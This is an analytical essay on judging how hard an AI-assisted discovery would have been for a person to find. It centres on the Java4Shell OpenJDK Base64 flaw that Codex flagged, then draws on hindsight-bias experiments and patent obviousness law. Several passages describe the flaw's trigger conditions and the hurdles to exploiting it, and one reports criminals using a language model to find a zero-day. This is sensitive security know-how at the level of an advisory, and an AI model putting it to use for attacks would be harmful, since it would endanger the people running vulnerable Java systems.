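# Estimating how hard an automated discovery would have been for a human to find

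## What does it mean to ask whether a person could have found it?

When an AI system finds a flaw in a program, a proof or a scientific result, people ask whether a human could have found it too, and how long that would have taken. The human search they are asking about never took place, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence, such as how long people take to solve comparable problems, or how many people had already looked in the same place. The question now comes up most often in software security, and a November 2026 flaw in the programming platform Java is a good case to start from.

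A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do things with a computer that its owner has not allowed. On November 17, 2026, the California security firm Calif published one in OpenJDK, the open-source code that most versions of Java are based on, and nicknamed it Java4Shell. It is listed as CVE-2026-114938 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that numbers vulnerabilities so that people in different firms can tell they are discussing the same one. About 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java, according to Volz and Freedman in *AI helps find major security bug in Java*.

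Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026) reports that Calif's researcher Quang Luong pointed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at complicated parts of OpenJDK, including the compiler and the cryptography. Most of the early findings were useless, but Codex flagged the flaw after about 20 minutes of persistent prompting. The model was GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI had opened to selected security clients on November 5, according to ITPro's *Java4Shell*. Calif says the discovery took about an hour, the first working exploit took two more hours, and the AI cost less than $200. (An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability, for instance to run an attacker's commands on somebody else's server.) The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, cited unnamed experts as saying that such work used to take top-tier hackers weeks or months.

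The flaw looks small. Base64 is a common way of writing binary data, such as a picture or a key, as plain text. To decode it faster, Java uses hand-written machine code that handles 64 bytes at a time. When the text ends in a certain malformed way, that code calculates a negative remaining length and writes 64 bytes where it should write two at most, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains. Java then rejects the text, but the extra bytes have already damaged neighbouring memory. The input that triggers the flaw is so short and plain that Engadget joked about it in *AI found a hole in Java, and it starts with 'AAAAAAAA...'*. The fix takes four lines, according to Cybersecurity360's *Java4Shell*.

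But a short trigger and a short repair are weak evidence of how hard the bug was to find. The faulty code runs only on processors with a particular set of instructions, which reached server chips in 2021 and 2022. It also runs only after Java has translated the decoder into machine code, which took about 10,000 decodings when the security firm Upwind tested it. On an older machine, or a nearly idle one, the mistake has no effect. Tom's Hardware's *Critical Java vulnerability puts millions of sites, services, and devices at risk* called the bug fairly deep, unlike the easy ones that AI often finds. Readers who see the trigger first will tend to think the bug was easy to find, partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an answer more foreseeable after learning it.

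### Three different questions

"Could a person have found Java4Shell?" can mean at least three things:

- Could a skilled person recognise the flaw and verify it when shown where it is?
- How many hours would a person have needed who went looking for it?
- Would anyone have found it by a given date?

People could clearly recognize the flaw once it was disclosed. Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026) appeared one day after the disclosure, and by then the security firm VulnCheck had worked out which processors the flaw needs and found that crashing an affected Java program is trivial. Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* adds that VulnCheck reproduced the flaw on the right kind of hardware. Another firm, Blackpoint Cyber, extracted secrets from memory. But they all knew where to look, so their results don't show how long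 a person would have taken to find the flaw without the disclosure.

There is little public evidence about how many hours a person would have needed. The only search with a reported time is Luong's own, and he had an AI agent. The estimate of "weeks or months" may be right, but it refers to "complex reverse-engineering" in general, and OpenJDK's source code is public. A specialist told to check this one decoder might plausibly have needed days, while someone told to find any serious flaw in Java might have taken months to find this one, or never found it.

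Somebody may have found the flaw before Calif did. The Italian security trainer Maurizio Siracusa told Cybersecurity360 that a fix was publicly proposed as a code change in September and stayed open for nearly two months before it was closed without being adopted. This is one commentator's claim, and it is not known who wrote the proposal. If he is right, a person could have found the flaw by any date after September, whether the work took an afternoon or half a year. A flaw that would take a competent person two days to find can also go unnoticed for years if nobody looks for it.

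People need different answers depending on why they want the estimate. Those who judge what a model adds, at AI companies or in government testing bodies, need to know how many hours a person would take, because they compare what a person can do with and without the model. Defenders deciding how urgently to act need to know the date by which someone would have found the bug, because an attacker may already have it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's makers know of it. CityNews' *Google disrupts hackers using AI to exploit an unknown weakness* (2026) explains that the name refers to the zero days engineers have had to prepare a fix. It reports that a criminal group found such a flaw in an administration tool, apparently with the help of a language model, and was planning a large operation around it when Google stepped in. How hard the criminals had worked made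 no difference to the tool's maker. Forecasters need both the hours and the date, plus a guess at how many people will be searching, to predict how many more such flaws will come to light and when.

### Whose hours?

An estimate in hours is meaningless unless we know whose hours they are. The person or team whose effort is being estimated is called the reference searcher. A usable description of the reference searcher includes their skill, tools, starting information and available time. Changing any of these can change the estimate by a large factor.

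The first thing to specify is the person's skill. "An expert" is too loose a description for Java4Shell, because the flaw lies where Java's internals meet the vector instructions of recent processors. Many excellent security researchers break into company websites for a living and seldom read machine code. @IT's *Javaに重大な脆弱性、JenkinsやKeycloakも突破口に 影響範囲と暫定対策は？*, a Japanese account, warns that not just anyone could match Luong's times, even with the same kind of help. It also reports that he had built an analysis pipeline and an attack strategy before he set the agent to work. The well-known figure of one hour leaves out that preparation, so a comparison with a human estimate should count preparation on both sides or on neither.

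Tools matter even more. Calif's announcement credits the hour to Luong, which in a sense settles the matter, because a person with AI help did find the flaw. In RBC-Ukraine's *GPT-6 Cyber знайшла небезпечну вразливість Java*, which summarises the New York Times, Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, describes the best hacker of the moment as a "centaur", part human and part machine. He says that small groups now do in hours what used to take large teams months, though still under the eye of experienced people. To isolate the model's share, the reference searcher has to work without it, but the comparison must also specify which other tools are allowed. Human bug hunters have relied for years on fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Taking away fuzzers along with the AI would make people look slower than they really were.

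It is harder to establish what information a search started with, sometimes even for the people who ran it. In April 2026, Calif asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to examine QEMU, a program that runs one computer inside another. In its opening prompts, Calif requested both flaws that a newer version had already repaired and new ones. Claude reported a serious flaw and produced a working exploit. The QEMU developers had just repaired that flaw in their latest release, and Calif (2026) could not tell from the transcript whether Claude had worked backward from the public repair or found the mistake unaided. These are very different tasks for a person, because the repair shows where the faulty lines are, while an unaided search starts with the whole program. Java4Shell presents the same problem because details leaked before the planned disclosure, so anyone who reported finding it after the leak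 may have had considerable help.

What a team can find also depends on its members' mix of skills, not only on their total hours. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, discussed an attack on the website software WordPress that joins several steps across distant parts of the code. Each step alone may have been within a person's reach, but PentesterLab thought that joining them would previously have taken several specialists, or an unreasonable amount of time from one researcher. So 400 hours from a team that covers all the parts may succeed where 400 hours from one member would not. But ten people with the same training who read the same file will mostly repeat one another's work.

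### Finding the flaw, seeing what it means, exploiting it

Press accounts often treat three separate tasks as one. The Standard wrote that an AI had discovered the Java flaw in three hours, but the AI spent two of those hours on the exploit. A person may be quick at one task and slow at another, or may never get to the next.

Finding Java4Shell requires noticing that a length can drop below zero, while understanding its impact requires tracing who can send text to the decoder. Upwind found that widely used login components pass a stranger's text to the decoder before checking any credentials. After Calif published, an outside researcher known as samczsun sent the firm an exploit that works on programs connecting to a hostile server, so a machine that offers no service of its own could also be at risk. Whoever proposed the September correction, if there was one, may have understood all of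 this or may have seen only an arithmetic error.

Outside researchers say the hard part is building the exploit. The attacker cannot choose the bytes that the decoder writes, has to prepare the server's memory beforehand, and needs a second weakness to learn where things are in that memory. Each target product also needs its own version of the exploit. Oracle, which sells commercial licences for Java, cited this complexity when it scored the flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity. Calif scored it 9.2 on a newer edition of the scale. Using a finished exploit is easy. Journalists who checked Calif's demonstration found that it took less than an hour.

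An estimate for one piece of work should therefore not be used for another. When Calif wrote up a flaw in Ghidra, a code-analysis tool from the US National Security Agency, it guessed that the work would normally take a researcher a week. That guess covers building the exploit but not noticing the flaw. The Standard's sentence giving "weeks or months" for Java4Shell is more ambiguous, because it could refer to the discovery, the exploit or both.

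### Attention and detectability

A flaw can stay hidden because it is hard to see or because nobody looked. Attention and detectability help distinguish between these explanations. Attention is the number of skilled person-hours spent looking where the flaw was. Detectability is the chance of finding the flaw per skilled person-hour spent looking there.

The fact that a flaw is still hidden doesn't show how hard it is to find, because that also depends on how much attention it has had. If a flaw has detectability d, and every hour of attention offers the same fresh chance of finding it, the probability that it is still hidden after A hours is (1 − d)^A. Suppose one flaw has a detectability of 1% per hour and has had 10 hours of attention, while another has a detectability of 0.01% per hour and has had 1,000 hours. Each has about a 90% chance of still being hidden, yet a person looking in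 the right spot would need about 100 hours on average to find the first and about 10,000 to find the second. After another 1,000 hours of attention to each, the first would almost certainly have been found, while the second would probably still be hidden.

These hours include only time spent on the right piece of code, but a searcher does not know in advance which piece that is. Search effort is the total number of person-hours before the finding, including dead ends. If only one hour in twenty goes to the right piece of code, 100 hours there means 2,000 hours of search effort.

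For Java4Shell neither quantity is known. Java's popularity is little evidence of attention, since the people who run it are not reading its decoder. ITPro wrote that the flaw had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, which is hard to reconcile with server chips that date from 2021 at the earliest. Attention can also shift suddenly, and here it did so without anything about the decoder becoming easier to see. TechRadar's *Java hit by major security flaw* reports that Luong turned to Java because of PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the web language PHP that Calif had published in October.

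Detectability depends on the search method. A fuzzer on an older processor would never have run the faulty code, however many malformed texts it tried, so detectability by that method was zero, but someone reading the source could have spotted the mistake on any laptop.

Assuming that every hour offers a fresh chance also overestimates human searchers, who tend to keep missing what they missed before. Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt*, the firm's index of its work, has a June 2026 entry by a researcher who had helped break an older scheme for compressing web traffic 14 years earlier. The researcher was then asked to review the replacement, which became part of the web protocol HTTP/2, and missed an attack that Codex has now found. The attack combines two techniques, one that makes small messages unpack into large ones and one that keeps a connection open so that the memory fills up. Both had been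 public for a decade, Luong said in a remark quoted in WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Codex Helps Expose Decades Old HTTP/2 Bomb Server Attack* (2026), and Codex read the server code and recognised that they fit together. Lack of attention cannot be the whole explanation, because an exceptionally well-qualified reader had reviewed the scheme. But that reviewer was judging a design, while Codex was reading programs that other people later built from it, so it is debatable whether they were looking at the same place.

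## Why does a finding look easy once it is known?

Once readers learn that the HTTP/2 attack combines two old techniques, they find it hard to imagine how an expert reviewer could have missed it. Psychologists have studied this difficulty since the 1970s, mostly with questions about history, medicine and puzzles. Their experiments show fairly clearly that people who know an answer tend to underestimate how hard it was to find, and for a few kinds of problem they also show by how much.

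### Fischhoff's experiments

The basic experiments date from 1975, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word passage about an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage came with four possible outcomes, which for this war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes, different for each group, as what had really happened. Only one outcome was true, so three of those four groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated from the passage how probable each outcome had been.

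Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21% among students who read no ending and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 such comparisons, and in all 24 the average probability was higher among students who read that the outcome had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more its odds rose when students read that it had happened. This matters for machine findings because the ones people argue about are usually surprising.

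The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who read of a British victory rated that detail 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, compared with 4.1 for those who read of a Gurkha victory and 4.3 for those who read no ending. Vulnerability reports have a similar effect on readers. A length calculation looks like thousands of other lines in a program until the reader learns that its result can be negative.

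Fischhoff acknowledged that part of the rise may be reasonable, because an outcome is some evidence of what was likely. A person who hears that an AI agent flagged Java4Shell after 20 minutes has learned something about how easy it was to find, at least for that agent. But two further experiments greatly weaken this defence. In one, 80 students had to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In the other, 94 students had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had read no ending, and the gain was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8. Estimating how much effort a human searcher would have needed is much like the second task, because it means working out what someone without the answer would have made of the material.

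### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviewed a literature of more than 800 papers and divided the bias into three components. Memory distortion means misremembering one's own earlier judgment, as when a developer who approved a piece of code later recalls having had doubts about it. Inevitability is a belief about the world, such as that a bug like that was bound to come out. Foreseeability is a belief about oneself, such as "I would have spotted that."

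The senses of inevitability and foreseeability distort estimates of search effort the most. A sense of inevitability distorts answers about whether anyone would have found a flaw by a given date. A sense of foreseeability distorts estimates in hours, because an expert asked how long a colleague would need is likely to start by imagining doing the work. Fischhoff's students seem to have done this too, since their guesses about other people's answers were close to what they thought they would have answered themselves.

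Each component has its own proposed mechanism. Memory distortion comes partly from forgetting. People who cannot retrieve an old judgment rebuild it from what they know now, and new information strengthens the memories that agree with it. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, an attempt to repeat a 2023 experiment, reports that in the original, people's recalled judgments shifted even when they had learned facts only about other objects of the same kind, and their estimates for new objects improved at the same time. So a researcher who has been reading about flaws in decoders might find an old decoder bug obvious without having seen its write-up. The researcher has learned something, but is mistaken to assume that a reference searcher working two years earlier had the same knowledge.

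A known outcome seems inevitable mainly because people can explain it. The better the causal explanation, the more certain the outcome seems, and people looking back tend to settle on one cause even when there were several. Surprise can strengthen this effect, but only when people manage to make sense of what surprised them.

The sense that an outcome was foreseeable depends more on how easy the thinking feels. In several experiments that Roese and Vohs review, people who had to give two explanations for an outcome showed more hindsight bias than people who had to give ten, because two are easier to think of. The effect disappeared when experimenters led people to attribute the feeling of ease or effort to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. Motives also matter, since people want the world to be orderly and like to think well of themselves.

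Psychologists disagree about how the three components of hindsight bias relate. Roese and Vohs arrange them in levels, with memory at the bottom, inevitability above it, and foreseeability at the top. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, follow the view that each can occur without the others. If that is right, a maintainer with an accurate record of what they thought in 2021 has dealt only with the memory component, and may still believe that the flaw was bound to be found.

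### Predicting how long other people will need

Fischhoff's students judged the probabilities of wars and riots, but participants in a few other studies judged how hard a problem would be for someone who had not seen the answer, which is closer to estimating search effort. In Kelley and Jacoby's 1996 study, as summarised by Koriat and Bjork (2005), people who had just solved an anagram were quite good at predicting how difficult others would find it, but people who had the solution in front of them were much less accurate. Being shown the solution deprives people of the experience that would give them some sense of the difficulty.

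Economists call the wider problem the curse of knowledge. People who know something cannot set it aside when predicting what people who don't know it will think. The name comes from a 1989 experiment by Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber. One group guessed companies' earnings from a report. A second group then traded assets whose value depended only on the first group's guesses. Traders who also knew the true earnings should have ignored them, but their prices drifted towards the true figures. Trading in a market reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

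In *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006) gave 14 students ten minutes to solve a puzzle that needed one insight. Six solved it. The average time was 422 seconds, and it would have been longer if the other eight had been allowed to continue. Another 99 students predicted how long a solver would take. Those who had seen only the puzzle predicted 281 seconds on average, while those who had also seen the solution predicted 216, nearly a quarter less. Both averages were too low. Predictors earned a cent for every second they predicted, but nothing if the prediction exceeded the solver's actual time. Given how the solvers did, predicting the full ten minutes would have earned the most on average, but only six of the 99 did so.

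In their second experiment, the error was larger. Sixty-six students watched 20-second clips that alternated between two nearly identical photographs, and predicted what share of their classmates would notice the difference. They could earn up to $10 per clip for accuracy. Among uninformed viewers, 20% noticed it. Students who did not know the difference beforehand predicted 30%, and those who did predicted 58%.

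These percentages can be converted to rough search times if we assume, as in the previous section, that every moment of looking has the same chance of success. If 20% of viewers notice the change within 20 seconds, the average time to notice it would be about 90 seconds. A success rate of 58% would imply about 23 seconds, so the informed students in effect underestimated the search time by a factor of four. The same factor can't be assumed for software, where a search lasts weeks and most people give up, but the example shows that an error that looks moderate in percentages can be large in hours.

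Students who found the change for themselves were no better at predicting how many others would find it. Thirteen of the 66 uninformed students spotted it, and they predicted that 63% of their classmates would too. Those who missed it predicted 22%, close to the actual 20%. This fits poorly with the anagram result, where solving the problem seemed to help. Perhaps solvers can tell which of two problems is harder but still misjudge how hard both are for the average person, who is slower than they are. For vulnerabilities, this means that a discoverer's claim that "it was pretty easy once I looked" deserves some suspicion even when it is sincere.

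Expertise can have a similar effect. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds in which experts on a piece of telephone equipment were worse than moderately experienced users at predicting how long novices would take to learn it. Yet people seem to trust informed predictors. In the puzzle experiment, another 53 students could tie their pay to a predictor who knew the solution or to one who did not, and 33 chose the one who knew. Similarly, an editor who wants to know how hard a flaw was to find will tend to ask someone who has already studied the exploit.

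Hindsight misleads people more on some types of problem than on others. Learning the answer to a trivia question often helps people predict how many others will know it, because they can tell when an answer is obscure. But the solution to an insight problem tends to look obvious to anyone who sees it. Vulnerabilities can be of either kind. A bug that lets a length drop below zero is like an insight problem, because it is obvious to anyone who is shown it. A flaw that depends on rarely documented processor behaviour is more like trivia, and an expert who is surprised by it may be right to conclude that few people would have known about it.

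### Reading the same scan with and without the diagnosis

In medicine, researchers can directly measure how much easier a finding looks in hindsight. Roese and Vohs begin with an imagined malpractice case. A physician finds nothing on an X-ray, a later X-ray clearly shows a tumour, and a second physician who has seen the later X-ray testifies that the first should have caught it. The earlier X-ray still exists unchanged, so researchers can test this claim by showing it to some readers who know about the cancer and to others who don't, mixing it for the second group with scans of patients who stayed healthy.

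Suppose informed readers call the cancer visible on 60 of 100 earlier scans, while blinded readers find it on 25. Then 25% is the better estimate of what a competent reader could have found, and the 35-scan difference measures how much knowing the answer inflated the informed readers' count. The comparison is fair only if the researchers also count false alarms, because a reader who marks every scan as suspicious will catch every cancer. Blinded readers may also look harder than they would in routine work, because they know that some of the scans in the study matter.

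Old source code also survives, so a similar test is possible for software. The gap would probably be wider, because a radiologist examining a chest X-ray has one picture and knows roughly what a tumour looks like, whereas someone auditing a large program has to choose which parts to read.

### What a bug write-up gives away

A write-up might quote 20 lines from a program of five million. Finding those 20 lines is equivalent to correctly answering about 18 yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the code left to search. The reader gets all 18 answers at the start. In the example from the previous section, a searcher spent only 100 of 2,000 hours on the right piece of code, so knowing where to look would have saved the other 1,900.

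The write-up also removes much of the remaining 100, because the reader learns from it that those lines contain a mistake. An auditor normally reads code that is almost all correct, and must repeatedly decide whether a slightly odd calculation deserves another hour, which it usually does not. A reader who knows that the calculation is wrong can keep going until they find the reason. The write-up often also gives the type of mistake and the conditions under which it matters.

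Fischhoff compared this kind of backward reasoning to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost. Most vulnerability write-ups also work backward. They go from the faulty line to the crash and then to the exploit, and leave out the suspicious-looking functions that turned out to be fine. Quang Luong's search for Java4Shell produced mostly useless reports at first, but nobody needs those reports to understand the flaw. A clear explanation helps the people who have to repair the program, but its coherent causal story and ease of reading also increase hindsight bias.

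Meuer and Oeberst (2022) note that hindsight bias has been found in written work such as Wikipedia articles, so someone who later estimates difficulty from published accounts may pick up the bias from them. Motavalli and Nestel (2016), in *Complexity in simulation-based education*, a review for people who train doctors and nurses, report that replaying events on video can strengthen hindsight bias, because the video shows events leading smoothly to the result. A recorded demonstration of an exploit presents events in much the same way.

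### How firm is the evidence?

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's classic experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, involved 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, about 73% of informed people gave higher answers than the average uninformed person. The figure in Fischhoff's own data was slightly over 70%.

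Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of 0.12, which would put about 55% of the people who knew the ending above the average of those who did not. The other failure in the catalogue, by Pinto in 2024, also concerned depressive symptoms, and its result is worded almost identically. The two entries may therefore rest on the same data, in which case the count would be one failure and one success.

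Studies of scientific results have replicated better so far, though there are few of them. In a 1977 experiment, Slovic and Fischhoff described studies to people, such as one that injected a female rat with blood from a mother rat, and asked how likely various results were. People who had already read a result thought it more likely, and more likely to occur again. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, again by Chen and colleagues, which succeeded with 608 people and an effect size of 0.40.

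The photograph experiment produced a much larger effect than any of these. The gap between 30% and 58% is nearly a full standard deviation. Knowing the outcome may distort people's judgment only modestly when they assess a vague historical passage, but a lot when they can see the answer. Finding a bug is closer to the second case, so the failed replications are less reassuring for software than they first appear. However, the photograph figures come from one class of business students and three clips.

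### When a result looks harder than it was

Hindsight bias can also reverse. Groß and Bayen describe an experiment by Nestler and colleagues in which people lost fictitious money on a risky share purchase and then rated the loss as less foreseeable than they had beforehand. In another study, workers who had lost their jobs showed less hindsight bias about the layoffs than colleagues who had kept theirs. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who had some control over a bad outcome protect themselves by saying nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders flatter themselves by saying they knew. However, some studies have found more bias after a bad outcome.

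People with different interests may sincerely disagree about how hard a vulnerability was to find. Those who maintained the faulty code have a reason to say the flaw was very well hidden, as does a company that sells an AI bug-finding service. Outsiders have a reason to call it a beginner's mistake.

People can also be awed by a machine's result because they don't understand it. In the experiments on ease of explanation, people found an outcome less foreseeable when they struggled to explain it. So a dense proof, or an exploit full of processor instructions, will seem beyond human reach to many readers mainly because it is hard to read. Java4Shell can look trivial to a reader who starts with the short trigger, and superhuman to one who starts with the vector instructions.

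Selective reporting exaggerates the awe people feel at automated discoveries. The public hears about the finding that worked, usually along with the strikingly little time it took, and seldom about the runs that produced nothing. A success that took an hour is less impressive if 50 similar hours produced nothing. Human successes are also reported selectively, but people have a lifetime of evidence about how often human efforts fail.

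It is unclear how large this opposite error is, because none of these experiments asked people to judge a machine's discovery. In the puzzle and photograph experiments, even the uninformed predictors thought the task was easier than it was, which suggests that underestimating difficulty is the more common mistake for small puzzles. That may not be true for a result from a famous company. An estimator can check for awe by asking whether they would give the same figure if a graduate student had published the finding.

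### Which remedies work?

Warning people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but this removed only about 15% of the effect, too little to distinguish from chance. Motavalli and Nestel report that knowing about the bias has not been shown to reduce it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) also concluded that warnings do little, and suggested that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might do more. Experience in the field does not reliably protect people either. A 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but a larger meta-analysis in 2004 found no relation.

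Among the methods that someone who already knows the outcome can use to reduce hindsight bias, considering alternatives has the best record. In a study by Arkes and colleagues, physicians who knew a patient's final diagnosis had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been correct. This reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Two or three alternatives seem to be the limit, because a person who struggles to think of a tenth may conclude that there were no real alternatives.

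For a vulnerability, the equivalent would be to name two or three other components that a sensible auditor might have examined first, and say how long the auditor would have stayed interested in each. For a finding that inspires awe, it would be to name two or three ways a person might have reached it. But Roese and Vohs explain that imagining a different past increases the bias when it supplies a satisfying cause, as in "if she had trained harder, she would have won." The security version is "if anyone had bothered to read the decoder, they would have found it", which sounds like an alternative but assumes that a reader would have noticed the flaw.

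Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) report a more hopeful result in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*. Explaining the bias to their 90 participants beforehand did not prevent it. When the true outcome of a short scenario was printed on the page, people rated its probability at 59% on average, compared with 50% among people who had not seen it. But when the first group judged the same scenario again immediately, with the outcome no longer on the page, their average fell to 49%. Salmen and colleagues think that people assume the experimenter wants them to use a prominently displayed outcome. If so, part of the bias comes from how the question is presented, and an estimator should get a description of the program and the task without the flaw on the same sheet. Two weeks later, participants' answers followed whichever judgment they had given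 last, so it would also be sensible to collect the uninformed estimate before discussing the answer.

This result calls for some caution. The participants had just learned what the typical bias looks like, and some may simply have lowered their numbers to match. The scenarios also had two outcomes that were about equally likely. A person who has seen where the two photographs differ will still see the difference after the caption is removed, and the same may be true of someone who has seen which line of code is faulty.

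Feedback helps a little. In a third experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, students repeatedly chose between relying on an uninformed predictor and paying a small fee to rely on an informed one. From the third round on, they saw the true success rate after each choice. The share who paid for the informed predictor fell from 37% in the second round to 19% in the sixth. Security experts seldom get this kind of feedback, because nobody runs the human search afterwards to see how long it would have taken.

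Hiding the answer from the estimator works better than correcting an estimator who already knows it. In the photograph experiment, students who knew the answer overestimated the success rate by 38 points and students who didn't overestimated it by 10, so hiding the answer removed about three quarters of the error. In the puzzle experiment it removed about a third, and predictions made without the answer were still well below the true time. An estimate of difficulty made without knowing the answer is therefore also likely to be too low, but by less.

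Estimates from experts who don't already know about a finding are hard to get. Once a flaw has been widely publicized, most qualified people have heard of it. A company could ask outside experts before disclosure, while it prepares the fix, but an expert who is asked how long it would take to find a serious flaw in Java's Base64 decoder will guess that there is one. The company would have to ask about several other components at the same time, including some with no known flaw, and the experts would have to believe that any of them might be sound.

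## How does patent law judge obviousness after the fact?

Patent examiners and judges cannot avoid hindsight, because they read a full explanation of an invention before deciding whether an ordinary practitioner would have found it. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention, usually for 20 years. Under American law, nobody can patent something that would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art" before the filing date, since others would soon have produced it anyway.

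### The skilled person and the steps of the test

The person of ordinary skill is a legal fiction that works much like a reference searcher. Officials imagine this person as a competent worker in the relevant field, at a stated date, who knows the prior art, meaning what was already known that is relevant. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966), an examiner or court first establishes what the prior art contained, then how the invention differs from it, and then how skilled an ordinary worker in the field was. Finally, they decide whether the difference would have been obvious to such a worker.

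The last step is undefined. Gregory Mandel, a law professor at Temple University, points out in *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016) that neither Congress nor the courts have ever said how large the gap between the invention and the prior art must be. He compared decisions by patent officials and federal judges and found that people in similar positions disagreed strikingly often. Anyone who asks security experts whether a bug was "obvious" should expect similar disagreement, which is a good reason to ask them instead how many hours a human would have needed to find it.

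The Graham case itself shows how easily hindsight affects judgments of obviousness. William Graham had rearranged the parts of a plough so that it broke less often in rocky soil. At the time, nobody fully knew why the arrangement worked. During the lawsuit, Graham's lawyer suggested that it let the plough's shank flex along its whole length. The Court replied that a skilled person who knew more flexing would help would "immediately see" what to do. Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious after All*, object that the insight about flexing came from Graham's own invention. The judges had assumed that their hypothetical worker already had this insight, which was the hard part, and assessed only the remaining step. Someone who says that any auditor would have checked Java's decoder once they realised the length could go negative is making the same mistake.

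For years the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, tried to prevent hindsight reasoning with a stricter rule. Before calling a combination of old ideas obvious, a court had to identify a teaching, suggestion or motivation that would have led a skilled person to combine them. In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), a dispute about an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, the U.S. Supreme Court found that the Federal Circuit had applied this rule too rigidly. It described the skilled person as someone of ordinary creativity, "not an automaton". It also held that a solution may be obvious because it was obvious to try, if people had a reason to solve the problem and a finite number of known, predictable options.

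That last condition allows a rough estimate of effort. If a problem has five known options, one of which works, and each takes two days to test, a searcher trying them in random order needs six days on average and ten at most. Someone looking for any serious flaw in a large program has no such list. Lemley and Durie, two patent lawyers, welcomed the greater attention after KSR to what scientists would actually think and do. But they warned that this requires evidence that patent offices and courts are poorly set up to collect.

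### Could they have, or would they have?

The European Patent Office uses the problem-and-solution approach. Examiners choose the closest piece of prior art, work out what technical problem the invention solves compared with it, and ask whether a skilled person facing that problem would have arrived at the invention. They have to state the problem without hinting at the solution. In decision T 2/83 (1984), a board of appeal at the Office held that there must be evidence that the skilled person would have made the change in the expectation of some improvement, not just that they could have made it.

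The distinction between what someone could have done and what they would have done is also useful outside patent law. An auditor could have read Java's decoder at any time and worked out what happens to malformed text on a recent processor. Whether they would have done so depends on what other work they had and whether anything in the code gave them a reason to keep going.

The gap between "could" and "would" grows quickly with the number of steps in a finding. Suppose there are five steps, each within an auditor's ability, but the auditor picks the right direction at each step only one time in four. The chance of getting all five right in a single attempt is about one in a thousand. Real searches have better odds, since partial success often shows where to go next. Still, showing that each step was easy does not show that the whole finding was easy, whether it is a proof or an exploit.

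### Signs from outside the invention

Courts also consider events surrounding the invention. The Supreme Court named commercial success, long-felt but unsolved needs and the failure of others as relevant evidence, and lawyers also argue from copying, licensing and near-simultaneous invention. The Federal Circuit requires judges to consider such evidence whenever a party offers it. As Lunney and Johnson observe, much of it appears only after the invention, so courts that forbid hindsight often rely on a form of it.

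Of these signs, failed attempts by others come closest to measuring search effort. Suppose a problem takes competent teams six months on average, with the same chance of success every month. The chance that three independent teams would all still have no solution after six months is then only about 5%, so three such failures suggest that the average is longer than six months. However, the teams may have been short of money, shared a blind spot or wanted a slightly different result. A patent owner also has a strong incentive to look for failures, while perhaps nobody recorded the easy successes.

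A long-felt need is weaker evidence of nonobviousness than failed attempts, because people may have wanted a solution without working on one. Sometimes the solution depends on a material or machine that nobody has made yet, and it becomes easy to find soon after someone makes it.

Near-simultaneous invention suggests that the prior art had brought the solution within reach. But Dreyfuss (2008) notes in *Nonobviousness* that changes in supply or demand also tend to produce simultaneous inventions. A new tool or a large prize can lead hundreds of people to work on the same problem, and two of them may solve it in the same month even though the typical searcher would have needed years.

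Commercial success is the weakest evidence of how much effort an invention took, since a product may sell because of its price or advertising. The nearest equivalent for a vulnerability is severity, and a severe flaw may still be easy to find.

### Mandel's mock jurors

*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reported the first experiment on hindsight bias in patent decisions, and a second followed in 2007. Law students acting as mock jurors read about the prior art and a person trying to solve a problem. The cases came from real lawsuits, simplified so that no technical training was needed. In one, the inventor wanted to teach baseball pitching without individual coaching, and the solution was a ball with the finger positions marked on it. In the other, the inventor wanted a fishing lure that tasted salty and mixed salt into the plastic. The foresight group was not told the solution and judged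 whether one would be obvious. The hindsight group read the same text with one extra sentence that revealed the invention.

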